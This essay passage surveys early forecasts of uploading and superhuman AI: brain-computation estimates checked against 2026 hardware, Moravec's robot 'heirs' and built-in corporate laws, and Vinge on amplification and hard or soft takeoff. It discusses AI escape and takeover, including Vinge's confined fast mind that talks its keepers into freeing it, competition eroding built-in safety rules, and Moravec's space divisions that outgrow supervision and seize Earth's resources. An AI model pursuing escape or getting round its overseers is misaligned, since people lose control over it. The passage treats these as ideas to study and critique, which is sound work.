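| Moravec, 1988 | Retina, multiplied by 10,000 | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer before 2010; $1,000 computer by 2030 |
| Merkle, 1989 | Energy used by nerve impulses | 2 × 10¹⁵ (overall range 10¹³ to 10¹⁶) | None |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, multiplied by 100,000 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer in the 2020s |
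| Bostrom, 1998, lower figure | Moravec's retina estimate | 10¹⁴ | Supercomputer, 2004 to 2008 |
| Bostrom, 1998, upper figure | Count of synapses and signals | 10¹⁷ | Supercomputer, 2015 to 2024 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Count of connections | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Supercomputer by 2010; $1,000 computer around 2020 or 2023 |
| Bostrom, 2005 postscript | Detailed simulation of each neuron | 2 × 10¹⁹ | None |

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, later reviewed the subject using both main approaches. It called Moravec's kind of estimate the functional method, and modelling the brain's mechanisms the mechanistic method. The two methods' results are closer than they appear in the table. Kurzweil mentioned that an efficient model of the brain's hearing system needed about 1,000 times less computation than the neurons it replaced could theoretically perform. A thousandth of his figure is 2 × 10¹³, which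 lies between Moravec's two estimates. Much of the difference between Kurzweil's and Moravec's totals therefore comes from whether one counts everything neurons could do or only what their job requires.

### What a wrong estimate costs

Experts disagreed even more widely. In August 1992, Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of parallel supercomputers, held a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine That Thinks". Vinge reported that a minority thought the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude (a factor of a thousand) of the brain's power. Most agreed with Moravec that parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, so computers might be as much as ten orders of magnitude short. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, making up three orders of magnitude takes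 15 years and making up ten takes 50.

Vinge thought that if the second minority was right, the Singularity might never come. If computers fell that far short, nobody would be able to automate the design work on which further progress depended, and hardware improvement might then level off in the early 2000s.

Kurzweil was much less worried about errors in the estimates. At the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), published in *Partisan Review*, Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil replied that being off by a factor of a thousand would delay his predictions by nine years, a factor of a million by 17 years and a factor of a billion by 26 years.

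If computing power doubles every T years and the brain needs k times more than expected, the delay is T × log₂(k) years. A factor of a thousand takes about ten doublings, a million about 20 and a billion about 30. His answer of nine years for a factor of a thousand therefore requires computing power to double every eleven months, and his other two answers require it to double about every ten months. With a two-year doubling time, the delays are 20, 40 and 60 years.

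Epoch AI, a research institute, has measured the actual rate for graphics processors, the chips most suited to this kind of calculation. Across 470 models released between 2006 and 2021, performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years. For 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI used a different measure, weighting each chip by how much buyers spent on it, and found a doubling time of 1.7 years.

| Doubling time | Delay if the brain needs 1,000 times more | A million times more | A billion times more |
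|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's answers (10 to 11 months) | 9 years | 17 years | 26 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| 1.7 years | 17 years | 34 years | 51 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 40 years | 60 years |
| 2.5 years | 25 years | 50 years | 75 years |

Kurzweil had a reason for choosing such a short doubling time. By his reckoning, computing power per dollar had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and about every year by the end. He explained the acceleration with a simple model. Better computers help people learn to build better computers, which gives ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the rate of growth itself rises. He fitted the following curve to the twentieth-century data:

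Calculations a second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This curve has a doubling time of about 1.2 years in 2000 and 11 months in 2023. It also gives delays of roughly 8.5, 16 and 23 years for the three errors, close to what he told Rothstein. The reply therefore depended on growth continuing to speed up for decades after the last data point.

His answer also left out how slower growth would change the original date. The curve gives 2.5 billion calculations a second for $1,000 in 2000, about 23 doublings short of the 2 × 10¹⁶ that Kurzweil estimated for the brain. If each doubling takes two years, $1,000 of computing would not match the brain until about 2046, even if his estimate was exactly right.

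### Hardware, scanning and a model of neurons

Uploading needs a powerful enough computer, a scan of a particular brain, and a model of neurons that can turn the scan into a working mind. The estimates in the first table give a date only for the computer. Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence, and he forecast the other two separately. He expected robots the size of blood cells to be able to scan a brain from inside its capillaries by around 2030. He also expected complete maps of the relevant features of a human brain in the third decade of the century.

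He based his confidence about scanning on the Human Genome Project. Critics had calculated that sequencing the genome would take thousands of years at the speed of the time, but the project finished slightly ahead of schedule. The comparison shows that a very slow measurement can become fast, but it is weak evidence for a particular date. Sequencers were already reading the right kind of information, while in 2001 nobody knew which details of a synapse a scan had to record.

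Kurzweil's best evidence on neuron models came from an experiment at the Institute for Nonlinear Science in San Diego, where researchers connected electronic neurons to living ones from spiny lobsters. The mixed network settled from irregular signalling into a stable pattern, as an all-living one does, so the electronic neurons could evidently take part in the activity of a small living network. An upload's neurons would also have to change with experience as the originals did, and the experiment, as Kurzweil described it, did not show whether electronic neurons could do this.

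Faster computers help engineered AI at least as much as uploading, which is one reason some of these writers expected AI to come first. Moravec argued that AI improves as quickly as its researchers' computers do. In an exchange published as Hanson and Moravec (1998), Hanson asked why, if the typical researcher's computer sets the pace, it wouldn't make sense to fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers.

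Brain research can also help AI before anyone is able to copy a person. Bostrom made "a wild guess" that by 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles to use them in a computer, without modelling any brain realistically. Kurzweil thought such knowledge would most often be used to build intelligent machines that were not copies of particular people. Only the detailed scan of one person's brain is specific to uploading, and the optimists had the least evidence for when that step would be possible.

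### The forecasts in 2026

The supercomputer forecasts proved fairly accurate. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's 10¹⁴ by October 2005, as Bostrom noted in his postscript. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, passed 10¹⁷ in 2018, within the range of dates Bostrom gave for the upper figure. China's Tianhe-2 reached Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ in 2013, about three years late.

The record for $1,000 computers is mixed. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $999, can in theory perform about 5.6 × 10¹³ operations a second at standard 32-bit precision. That is more than five times Moravec's 1988 figure, five years before his deadline, but only about half his 1998 figure of 100 million MIPS. However, he was counting simple instructions, and modern chips are rated by arithmetic on decimal numbers. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*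 converts his 1998 figure to about 3 × 10¹³ of these arithmetic operations a second. By that measure the card is fast enough to confirm his prediction for the 2020s.

Kurzweil was too optimistic. At 32-bit precision the card is about 360 times too slow for his figure. That comparison is a little unfair, because he assumed that computers would use a less demanding kind of calculation suited to neural networks. Modern AI typically uses lower precision, which is faster, according to Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025). Nvidia's highest advertised figure for the card is 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 4-bit precision and counting operations that the chip can skip. This is still eleven times too slow, two years after the later of Kurzweil's dates, and correcting for inflation since 2001 closes less than half of the gap.

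The RTX 5080 falls much further short on memory, although Bostrom had expected speed to be the bottleneck. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes, and observed that computers had always had about a megabyte of memory for each MIPS. The card has 16,000 megabytes, about 6,000 times too little. Disks could hold the rest, but the card would be idle most of the time while data loaded from them.

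Scanning has made progress, but on a much smaller scale than a human brain. In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. A human brain has some 600,000 times as many neurons. In April 2025, a group of American laboratories called MICrONS published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex. They had also recorded the activity of tens of thousands of neurons in that tissue while the mouse watched videos, which gives evidence of what many of the cells do. Moravec's figure for the volume of a human brain is 1.5 million times that of the mapped tissue.

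In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues also used the fly for a modest test of whether a wiring map can be turned into a working model. They simulated almost the whole fly brain, giving every neuron the same simple rule for when to fire. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted many of the cells that make a real fly extend its mouthparts to feed. This is encouraging for uploading, since they had measured very little about the individual cells beyond their connections and whether each excites or inhibits its neighbours. But the model's connection strengths were fixed, so the simulated fly could not learn.

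## Uploading as a way to keep up with machines

Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by about 2030 and machines to keep improving after that. His argument for uploading, which he made in his 1986 essay and in *Mind Children*, depends on what he thought would happen to people then. It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Machines will surpass people in every area.
2. People who stay as they are will then have no part in what matters.
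3. A person whose mind runs on the same hardware as the machines can improve as fast as they do.
4. Therefore anyone who wants to take part should upload.

Moravec defended the first premise by comparing robots with animals. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) describes four generations of general-purpose robots, one for each decade from 2000 to 2040. The first would have the brainpower of a reptile and follow fixed programs. The second would learn from its mistakes like a mammal, and the third would rehearse a task in simulation before attempting it. The fourth would reason as well as people do and could design its own successors. He expected each generation to be profitable, so someone would always have a reason to build the next. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of *Robot* (1999), he called intelligent machines "a near-term inevitability", barring cataclysms. He was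 less certain when the science-fiction writer Charles Platt interviewed him for *Wired*. *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995) reports that he rated his projection at least 50 per cent probable.

The second premise is partly a matter of taste. Moravec wanted to spend "a few eons" exploring the universe, and he thought a long life would lose much of its point if machines had to explain their discoveries to him in baby-talk. People who care more about their families than about physics might not mind. Moravec himself later described how pleasant their lives could be in *The Age of Robots*, where the entire human race retires on the earnings of automated industry. He compared this to life in Kuwait or a lazier Switzerland. He thought our tribal past had prepared us well to be idle rich, since a hunter-gatherer in a good location could collect several days' food in an afternoon.

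*Mind Children* considers two alternatives to uploading for people who want to keep up with machines. Genetic engineers might design better brains, but these would still be made of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, and their neurons would still switch less than a thousand times a second. Moravec called such a superhuman "a second-rate kind of robot". Surgeons might instead transplant a human brain into a robot body, but its intelligence would remain limited and fixed. Only uploading would turn the mind into a program that its owner could run faster and rewrite.

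### What an upload would have to give up

Moravec soon found a problem with the third premise. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) imagined a future in which a computer network fills most of the inhabited universe. Uploads and AIs live there and earn their memory and computing time in something like a free market. Those that produce too little shrink and disappear.

An upload does badly in this market because it needs a simulated body. People in sensory deprivation tanks begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours, so Moravec thought a human mind would always need the illusion of a body in familiar surroundings. An uploaded accountant might see the entries in her ledger as gold coins, while a competing AI would work on the numbers directly. Moravec compared the upload to someone in a deep-diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins.

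He estimated that a human mind takes up less than 10¹⁵ bits, and he allowed a thousand times as much, or about 10¹⁸ bits, for a simulated body and its surroundings. An equally intelligent AI without a body might need only the 10¹⁵ bits for the mind, in which case the upload would need about a thousand times as much memory as its competitor.

Uploads could cut this cost in stages, starting by replacing the simulated body and the parts of the mind that interpret the senses with simpler programs that produce roughly the same experience. They would still lag behind AIs designed for their jobs, so they might buy programs from the AIs to replace their innermost mental processes, one by one. Moravec conceded that a few might make a living from "human-flavored art". The rest would have a strong incentive to continue until the resulting mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

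An upload running on the same hardware as an AI has the same raw speed but uses it less well. To keep pace, an uploaded person would have to give up the human design of their mind. In *Mind Children*, Moravec had dismissed genetically engineered superhumans because they kept too many human limitations, and by 1992 he was making much the same complaint about uploads.

Filiss credited Moravec with honesty about this, but quoted the passage as evidence against pattern identity. If competition forces an upload to replace the pattern, the person has not lasted either. Moravec had already accepted something close to this in 1986, when he wrote that an immortal can hope only for "a limited continuity over the short run", and that ordinary death differs from this mainly in being more abrupt. His position is consistent, but it makes uploading worth less than it first appears, because a person who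 uploads takes part only for a while, and what eventually carries on may have little to do with him.

### Machines as heirs

If an upload has to become much like an AI, then in Moravec's view it doesn't matter in the long run whether it started out as a person. In *Mind Children*, he predicted a world in which the human race had been usurped by "its own artificial progeny", and he insisted that this was not oblivion.

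Moravec reasoned that people inherit a culture as well as genes, and increasingly store that culture outside their bodies, in libraries and computers. He thought that once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, they could carry on the culture without us, and he therefore regarded them as "mind children". In his synopsis of *Robot* (1999), he wrote that we should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". The publisher's description of the book quotes him as trusting them with this inheritance because they will learn our skills and share our goals and values. He told Platt that robots would no more make us extinct than children make their parents' generation extinct.

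Moravec's comparison of robots to children explains why someone might be proud of what robots achieve, but it is a poor reason to make way for them. Parents grow old and die whatever their children do, whereas he expected the robots themselves to displace us.

The claim that robots will share our values is also hard to reconcile with Moravec's 1986 argument that competition reshapes whatever survives. If that argument is right, the robots won't keep our values for long. Moravec could reply that our biological descendants wouldn't keep them either, and over millions of years he may be right. But he wanted to speed the process up, and admitted that this would erode what we are now more quickly. Anyone who values particular human things, such as friendship or music, has a reason to prefer the slower route.

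Leithauser, reviewing *Mind Children* for *The New Yorker* in January 1989, called it a tonic book but thought it undeservedly cheerful in places. He noticed that Moravec first put "pleasure" and "pain" in quotation marks, as names for signals that make a robot continue or stop what it is doing, but then dropped the marks and treated the signals as feelings. Leithauser objected that Moravec had skipped the central dispute in AI, which is whether some part of human life will always be beyond the reach of machines. The omission also weakens the case for robots as heirs, because leaving the future to them would be a much greater loss if they felt nothing than if they enjoyed it.

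Leithauser's other main objection was to immortality. He suggested that mortality shapes our lives so thoroughly that a deathless human being might not be human at all. Individuals would live on, but the species whose hopes had always fitted into about seventy years would vanish. He also worried about art, because we can appreciate *Hamlet* or *Gilgamesh* across centuries only while we are as helpless before death as the people who made them. Immortals might create extraordinary works, but he thought that much of what we now revere would "suffer in translation". This objection applies more to uploading than to robots, since uploading would make people immortal. Leithauser did not discuss whether uploads or robots would be the greater threat to everyone else.

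Other critics were harsher. Platt reported that the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, that Roger Penrose twice called Moravec's ideas "horrific", and that the reviewer Poovan Murugesan accused Moravec of "irresponsible optimism". Filiss thought uploading might be the most perfect method ever devised of wiping out the human race, though an unintentional one. His charge depends on his view that an upload is only a facsimile of the person it replaces. Someone who accepts pattern identity has no reason to count the operation itself as a killing.

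Platt asked about people who did not want this. Moravec answered that they would get used to it, and that nobody would force robots on them because customers could decide whether to buy each new model. But refusing to buy a robot does not protect people from the robots others buy, and Moravec did not expect owners to control the machines forever.

### Marsupials, taxes and robot law

In *Robot*, Moravec was blunter about what might happen to people who remained biological. Joy (2000) quotes the best-known passage at length in *Why the future doesn't need us*. South America was once an island continent populated by marsupials, including pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. When the isthmus of Panama rose, placental mammals with slightly better metabolisms and nervous systems arrived from the north. According to Moravec, they eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few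 thousand years. He thought superior robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live.

Later research casts doubt on this history. *South America is filled with mammals of North American origin*, published in The Conversation, attributes much of the decline to a cooling climate, which had hit South American mammals especially hard by about 5 million years ago. The sparassodonts, the continent's marsupial-like predators, were already largely gone when the northern carnivores arrived, and the two groups probably never met. The fossil study reported in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals when Americas collided evident today* (2020) also attributes the imbalance between the two continents to unusually high extinction among southern mammals.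 High extinction doesn't rule out competition, but the northerners' superiority is no longer the obvious explanation.

Moravec's conclusion does not depend on the comparison with marsupials, because it rests on prices. The more serious difficulty is that people, unlike marsupials, can own property. If robot industries bid up the price of land and energy, anyone who owns land or shares in those industries becomes richer too. Moravec had noticed this in *The Age of Robots*, where he wrote that a company can replace its workers but its owners remain unless they sell. A free market would therefore price out people who own nothing long before it priced out shareholders. Similarly, an upload with a large enough income from property could afford to keep its simulated body, however inefficient.

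Moravec did not want people's survival to depend on whether they owned shares. He mentioned a proposal by James Albus, a government expert on automation, to give every citizen stock in trusts that owned the automated industries. Moravec himself proposed taxing robot companies to fund pensions and lowering the retirement age until it reached birth. Only humans would vote, so they would set the taxes. The plan would work only if machines far more intelligent than the voters continued to obey them.

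To make sure that they did, Moravec wanted to put the law inside the machines. In each corporation, powerful reasoning programs would plan what to do, while a much simpler part defined which outcomes were desirable. Voters would require corporate law, including human rights and antitrust rules, to be built into the simpler part. Such a corporation would have no desire to cheat, but it might interpret the rules creatively, so people would have to tune it for a while until it respected their intention. "Police" clauses would require law-abiding corporations to act together against a rogue one, by refusing it services or by force. The antitrust rules would break up any corporation that grew too large. Moravec kept the central idea in *Robot*. Joy quotes him as saying there that the main job of humans in the 21st century is "ensuring continued cooperation from the robot industries".

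Platt objected that the police clauses were a second set of rules to deal with robots that broke the first, and that the whole system seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, and added that designing these machines and their laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did. In his 1991 essay, he had predicted that robot slaves would slowly develop "a volition and purposes of their own" as they made more of their own decisions, an outcome the inbuilt laws are supposed to prevent.

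Moravec also did not think the laws would work forever. He expected companies to move dangerous research into space, where some divisions would outlive the parent firms that had supervised them. These divisions would redesign themselves and compete until they had far outgrown the robots on Earth, and eventually they would want the planet's resources. Moravec told Platt he didn't think humanity would last long after that, but the takeover would be "swift and painless".

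### Exile for transformed humans

Moravec's scheme also covered uploads, which he saw as a potential danger. In *The Age of Robots*, he recalled the methods in *Mind Children* for replacing every part of a person's body and brain, then warned that a human not bound by corporate law could become "seriously dangerous" if transformed into a robot able to extend itself. Joy quotes a stronger warning from *Robot* about the danger of a human "once transformed into an unbounded superintelligent robot". Without restrictions, Moravec thought, such people might routinely trample the planet, whether they meant to or not. He thought a ban would not be enough, because some would convert themselves in secret and there would be "very ugly confrontations" when others found out.

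His compromise was to let people on Earth improve their biology within broadly human limits. Anyone who wanted more would have to renounce their legal standing as a human, and with it their vote, their pension, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return they would receive enough money to set up a home in space, and complete freedom there. Voters might also let an emigrant leave behind a copy psychologically modified to prefer staying. Seven years after offering uploading as the way to keep up with machines, Moravec was thus proposing that anyone who used it to outgrow human limits should leave the planet. *The Age of Robots* also appeared in the proceedings of the Extropy Institute's first conference in 1994, so his fellow enthusiasts could read the proposal.

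Moravec treated robots and transformed humans differently because he thought it was easier to build obedience into a machine than to impose it on a person. He wrote that enslaving a human takes force, indoctrination and constant vigilance, but that engineers can build a robot to enjoy serving. Engineers could also install the same laws in an upload, since its mind is a program too. Moravec did not propose this, perhaps because it would mean overriding a person's existing motives.

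In space, the difference between the human emigrants, whom Moravec called "Ex-humans", and the orphaned corporate divisions, which he called "ex-companies", largely disappears. The ex-companies would start with inbuilt laws that mattered less and less as the companies rewrote themselves, while the Ex-humans would have no compulsory laws from the start. He expected both groups to behave decently, since few people would choose to become psychopaths and immortals with long memories would trade only with those they trusted. But a good reputation protects someone only while others want to deal with them. Moravec wrote that the others would probably eat anyone who failed to keep up, and that this might routinely happen to humans who stayed too long on Earth before converting.

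Moravec believed that uploading was possible. When he wrote about inevitability, he mainly meant intelligent robots, though he also thought that some people would transform themselves even if it was illegal. He considered uploading highly desirable for people who wanted to explore, but he saw no lasting benefit to civilisation, because he expected robots and uploads to end up indistinguishable. That expectation implies that uploading would have no long-term safety advantage either.

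Moravec does not call uploads safer than robots in any of his essays from 1986 to 1993, his synopsis of *Robot*, the passages Joy quotes from the book or his interview with Platt. His most direct comparison, in *The Age of Robots*, favours robots as long as their built-in laws hold. The closest he seems to come to a safety argument for uploading is in a panel discussion from 2000, recorded in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*. The speaker who presented the case for robotics, evidently Moravec, called full downloads one possible way of "evading biotechnological problems". He was presumably thinking of hazards such as engineered diseases, which could not infect a mind in a computer. That would make uploading safer than remaining biological, but not necessarily safer than building robots.

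## Amplified humans as their own successors

Moravec hoped to keep robots obedient for a while by building laws into them. Vinge thought competition would defeat any such laws, so he looked for another way for people to survive. In his 1993 essay, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The best outcome he could imagine was for people to become superhuman themselves.

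Three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence start from living people, and the fourth is a computer that wakes up. None of the three copies a mind into a computer. Vinge was most interested in two of them, networks and interfaces, which he grouped as intelligence amplification (IA).

### Why amplification looked easier than AI

Vinge thought intelligence amplification (IA) was very likely much easier than building an AI, because it starts with a working human mind, in which "the hardest development problems have already been solved". Someone building an AI has to work out what human intelligence is and then make a machine that has all of it. He believed IA was already under way, mostly without its developers noticing. He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test.

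Most of the research Vinge suggested was modest. He wanted some chess tournaments to admit teams of a person and a computer, and he wanted decision software that takes guidance from its user as well as informing them. More ambitiously, he considered wiring computers into the brain. He thought a link carrying 100 bits a second would help stroke victims who otherwise had to choose from menus, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second. In 2003 annotations, he noted that Good had proposed the same kind of chess team in 1965 and had speculated that a partnership of people and machines might come before the ultraintelligent machine.

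The argument from ease is strongest for shallow kinds of amplification. A search engine helps people who know nothing about neurons. But Vinge admitted that a link to the optic nerve would require knowledge of the fine structure of vision and an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. If the link had to add to the brain's existing pathways, the problem became "vastly more intractable". He suggested having the electrodes in place while an embryo's brain was still forming, and trying this on animals. Amplification gets harder when it starts to change the mind itself, and its developers then need much of the knowledge about the brain that they had hoped to do without.

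### Why nobody could stop or confine a superhuman mind

Vinge did not think governments could prevent the Singularity, even if they all understood the danger and were terrified of it. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one only ensures that someone else gets it first. This argument is stronger against a national ban than against a treaty, since countries that all stop lose no advantage to one another. But a treaty would have to specify which advances to forbid, and Vinge expected the decisive one to surprise even the researchers who made it.

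Vinge claimed only that the Singularity would happen if it could. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes how he invited 34 people to comment on the idea in 1998, and thirteen did. In his replies, Vinge said that the most likely obstacle was software. He proposed a half-joking "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which states that the effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount of effectiveness, so exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in what computers can do.

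Eric Drexler, who wrote about nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being the prisoner. You are locked in your house with a limited data link to your keepers, who think a million times more slowly than you do, so ten years for you are about five minutes for them. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of your own time you would come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

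Speed gives the prisoner more time to plan but no extra information. If a keeper takes ten seconds to type a reply, the prisoner waits nearly four months for it, and he can't learn how the keepers react until they do. Careful keepers could also refuse to act on advice they did not understand, but they would then get much less from their prisoner and, if Vinge was right about competition, would lose to keepers who took more risks.

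He made the same point about rules built into the machine's mind. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition among people would favour the more dangerous machine. Moravec's "police" clauses, under which law-abiding companies act together against a rogue, are only a partial answer, because they work only while those companies are together stronger than the rogue.

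### Weak and strong superhumanity

The prisoner in the locked house differs from an ordinary human only in speed. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would be a more profound difference, which he could not describe precisely but illustrated with a dog. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight, even after a thousand years of living as a dog, though the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the mind first.

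He expected a weakly superhuman mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, three weeks is more than 57,000 years. Elsewhere in the essay, he thought a mind that never grew would look like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, or little more than a day of outside time at the same speed.

An upload running faster than the brain it came from is weakly superhuman by this definition, and Vinge said so. Hanson had told the Extropians that Vinge "explicitly disavows" Bostrom's analysis of nanotechnology and uploads. In a message that Hanson forwarded to the list, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, replied that he did not think he had written off the upload scenario. He saw "a special virtue" in uploading because it avoids most people's arguments that such things are impossible. But he thought its most conservative form would give only weak superhumanity.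 Outsiders would see a form of superhumanity, but the uploads would not become much greater within themselves, and even their immortality would be limited to what "the original blueprint" allowed.

"Weak" describes what such a mind can think, and the mind may still be able to harm other people. If Vinge's argument against confinement works at all, it applies to a fast upload, because the prisoner who escapes in it is human.

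By 1998 Vinge also found it more plausible that even a strongly superhuman mind might have something like a person in charge. He wrote to his critics that the self-aware part might be no deeper than a human being, but with extraordinarily good "intuition" supplied by vast processes it was not conscious of. An amplified person could be the part that makes the decisions, and much would then depend on what that person wanted.

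### Why Vinge doubted that amplified humans would be safer

Vinge wrote that he had hoped his discussion of IA would "yield some clearly safer approaches to the Singularity". Looking back over his proposals, he was sure only that people should consider them and that they might provide more options. Some struck him as a little scary on their face.

One of Vinge's informal reviewers had pointed out that intelligence amplification for individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Vinge also worried that millions of years of evolution had taught humans to regard competition as deadly, although losers in the modern world often copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. He thought a creature built from nothing "might possibly be a much more benign entity" than one with a core of "fang and talon". He noted that even amplifying everyone together, with the Internet waking up along with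 all mankind, could be seen as a nightmare.

The two worries need different remedies. An elite is dangerous because it has power that everyone else lacks, and the owners of an obedient AI would be dangerous for the same reason. The worry about evolution would remain even if everyone were amplified equally.

Vinge wrote that if people could have their most extravagant hopes, they would ask for humans to "become their own successors", so that knowledge of our roots would temper any injustice. People who remained unaltered would be treated kindly, and might even appear to be the masters of godlike slaves. This is the nearest the essay comes to a safety argument for amplification, since a being that remembers having been human may treat the remaining humans better. But Vinge also argued that a mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, and he asked what fellow-feeling it could have, once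 it was great enough, with "the soul that it was originally". If it would have little, its memories would protect other people only in the early stages.

### Evolved motives and unknown ones

Vinge's comparison depends on what the designed mind would want, which he left open. Evolution gave people a readiness to fight their rivals, but also sympathy and a love of their children. A mind built from scratch would have none of these unless its makers put them there. It could also do harm without being hostile, as the robot companies in Moravec's free market do when they make it too expensive for people to survive.

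A defender of Vinge's doubt could reply that engineers can choose the machine's goals. But those engineers are humans, with the same competitiveness that worried Vinge, and some work for armies. He had already argued that competition would push them to leave out strict safety rules. A mind with gentle motives might not need such rules, so it could be safe without being less capable. But if it does not care about winning, it may lose to a mind that does, and competition would then select against gentle motives too.

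We know roughly how people behave when they gain power over others, and the record supports Vinge's doubt. Living among equals who can punish him does much to restrain an ordinary person, but someone who thinks a million times faster than his neighbours has no equals. We can therefore partly predict an amplified human's faults, while a designed mind with unknown goals could turn out much better or much worse. This argument supports little more than Vinge's "might possibly". It refutes the claim that amplified humans are clearly safer, but it gives little reason to trust a designed mind whose goals nobody has checked. Yudkowsky later made a much fuller case for building AI first.

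Vinge (1996), in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, did not think evolution was entirely brutal. He pointed out that bacteria exchange genes even as they compete, so the losers often contribute to later solutions. Corporations, too, can fail while their employees survive and take what they know elsewhere. He thought evolution seems so unpleasant to us because we have a strong sense of where the self ends and others begin. He expected competition to be more like sharing in a post-human network whose minds could merge and divide.

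If he was right about that, the riskiest kind of amplification makes one person very powerful while leaving their sense of self intact. Speeding up an upload does this, although an upload with a backup copy would have less reason to treat every contest as life or death.

### Hard and soft takeoff

Amplification can help only if people have time to use it. In his 2003 annotations, Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. He thought people could plan for a soft takeoff and experiment along the way, while a hard one would be like an avalanche. In the version he found most nightmarish, two countries, each with a secret project, race to achieve superhuman power. They might do decades' worth of spying in the last few hours, and both might surrender all human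 judgment to some very destructive goal.

Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff, which he told his critics in 1998 would be "ever so much safer", but he expected a very fast one. That September, he ranked a very hard takeoff, arising from huge numbers of small networked devices, first among the possible outcomes. He ranked no Singularity at all second, because of the software problem, and intelligence amplification (IA) tied for third. He also warned that IA might be slow to develop but explosive once it happened.

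Vinge returned to the subject in September 2005 at the Accelerating Change (2005) conference, held at Stanford on the theme of AI and IA. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) now defined a hard takeoff as one that might take less than 100 hours and a soft one as taking years. He found IA attractive as a way of trying for a soft takeoff, partly because thousands of researchers were already working on it. IA might also let them keep up as events approached the runaway. That might not slow anything down, but it could allow some thought and control, and the Internet would let very large numbers of people follow events and offer advice.

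Vinge then gave the case against, which he credited to his friend Mike Gannis. Gannis argued that people carry "millions of years of bloody baggage" in the back of their brains, whereas machines designed from scratch could be much less destructive. If we are going to turn ourselves into gods, he said, he would trust only one person to go first. According to Vinge's notes, Gannis pats himself on the chest as he says this. Vinge accepted all of this except Gannis's last sentence, and said that any analysis of IA should include the danger.

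He suggested two remedies. Because nobody can ban secret military research on IA, he wanted much more encouragement for public research. He also wanted as many people as possible to benefit from the results, because humanity as a whole is "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom". Wide access directly addresses the problem of the sinister elite. It doesn't remove the bloody baggage, but many amplified people of roughly equal power could restrain one another, much as ordinary people do now. However, armies can read public research too, and mutual restraint works only if amplification spreads faster than any one person or army can pull ahead, which is plausible over decades but hardly possible in 100 hours.

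Udell (2005), in *Accelerating Change 2005*, reported that everyone at the conference wanted a soft takeoff, "not that we'll have a choice, mind you". He also noticed that believers in strong AI wanted to hear about true machine intelligence and were less interested in networks that amplify human intelligence.

Five years later, Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, observed that many enthusiasts regarded IA as "a safe and comforting path", because someone who keeps getting smarter might find the Singularity as easy to navigate as earlier technological revolutions. People around the amplified person would have no such comfort. Vinge thought that IA might proceed gradually, but that an extreme form arriving abruptly would not be "especially safe", because humans are "naturally bloody-minded". In the same talk he mentioned uploading only as one of the human-centred possibilities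 on which enthusiasts had concentrated, and he did not compare its dangers with those of AI. But an upload that made a person think a thousand times faster overnight would be the kind of abrupt change he distrusted.

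## Gradual merger of people and machines

Vinge distrusted any change that would make one person superhuman overnight. Kurzweil expected people to merge with machines over most of a century, and almost everyone to take part. People would start with medical implants, add more and more artificial memory and reasoning to their brains, and eventually keep their whole minds in computers. By then, he thought, nobody could say where people ended and machines began, so there would be no separate race of machines to fear.

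### From implants to software-based people

The first stage of the merger had already begun. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) described patients with advanced Parkinson's disease who arrived at a French clinic on stretchers, unable to move. When the doctor switched on the electrodes in their brains, they got up and walked around. Kurzweil expected implants that improve sight, hearing, memory and reasoning to be coming onto the market by 2029.

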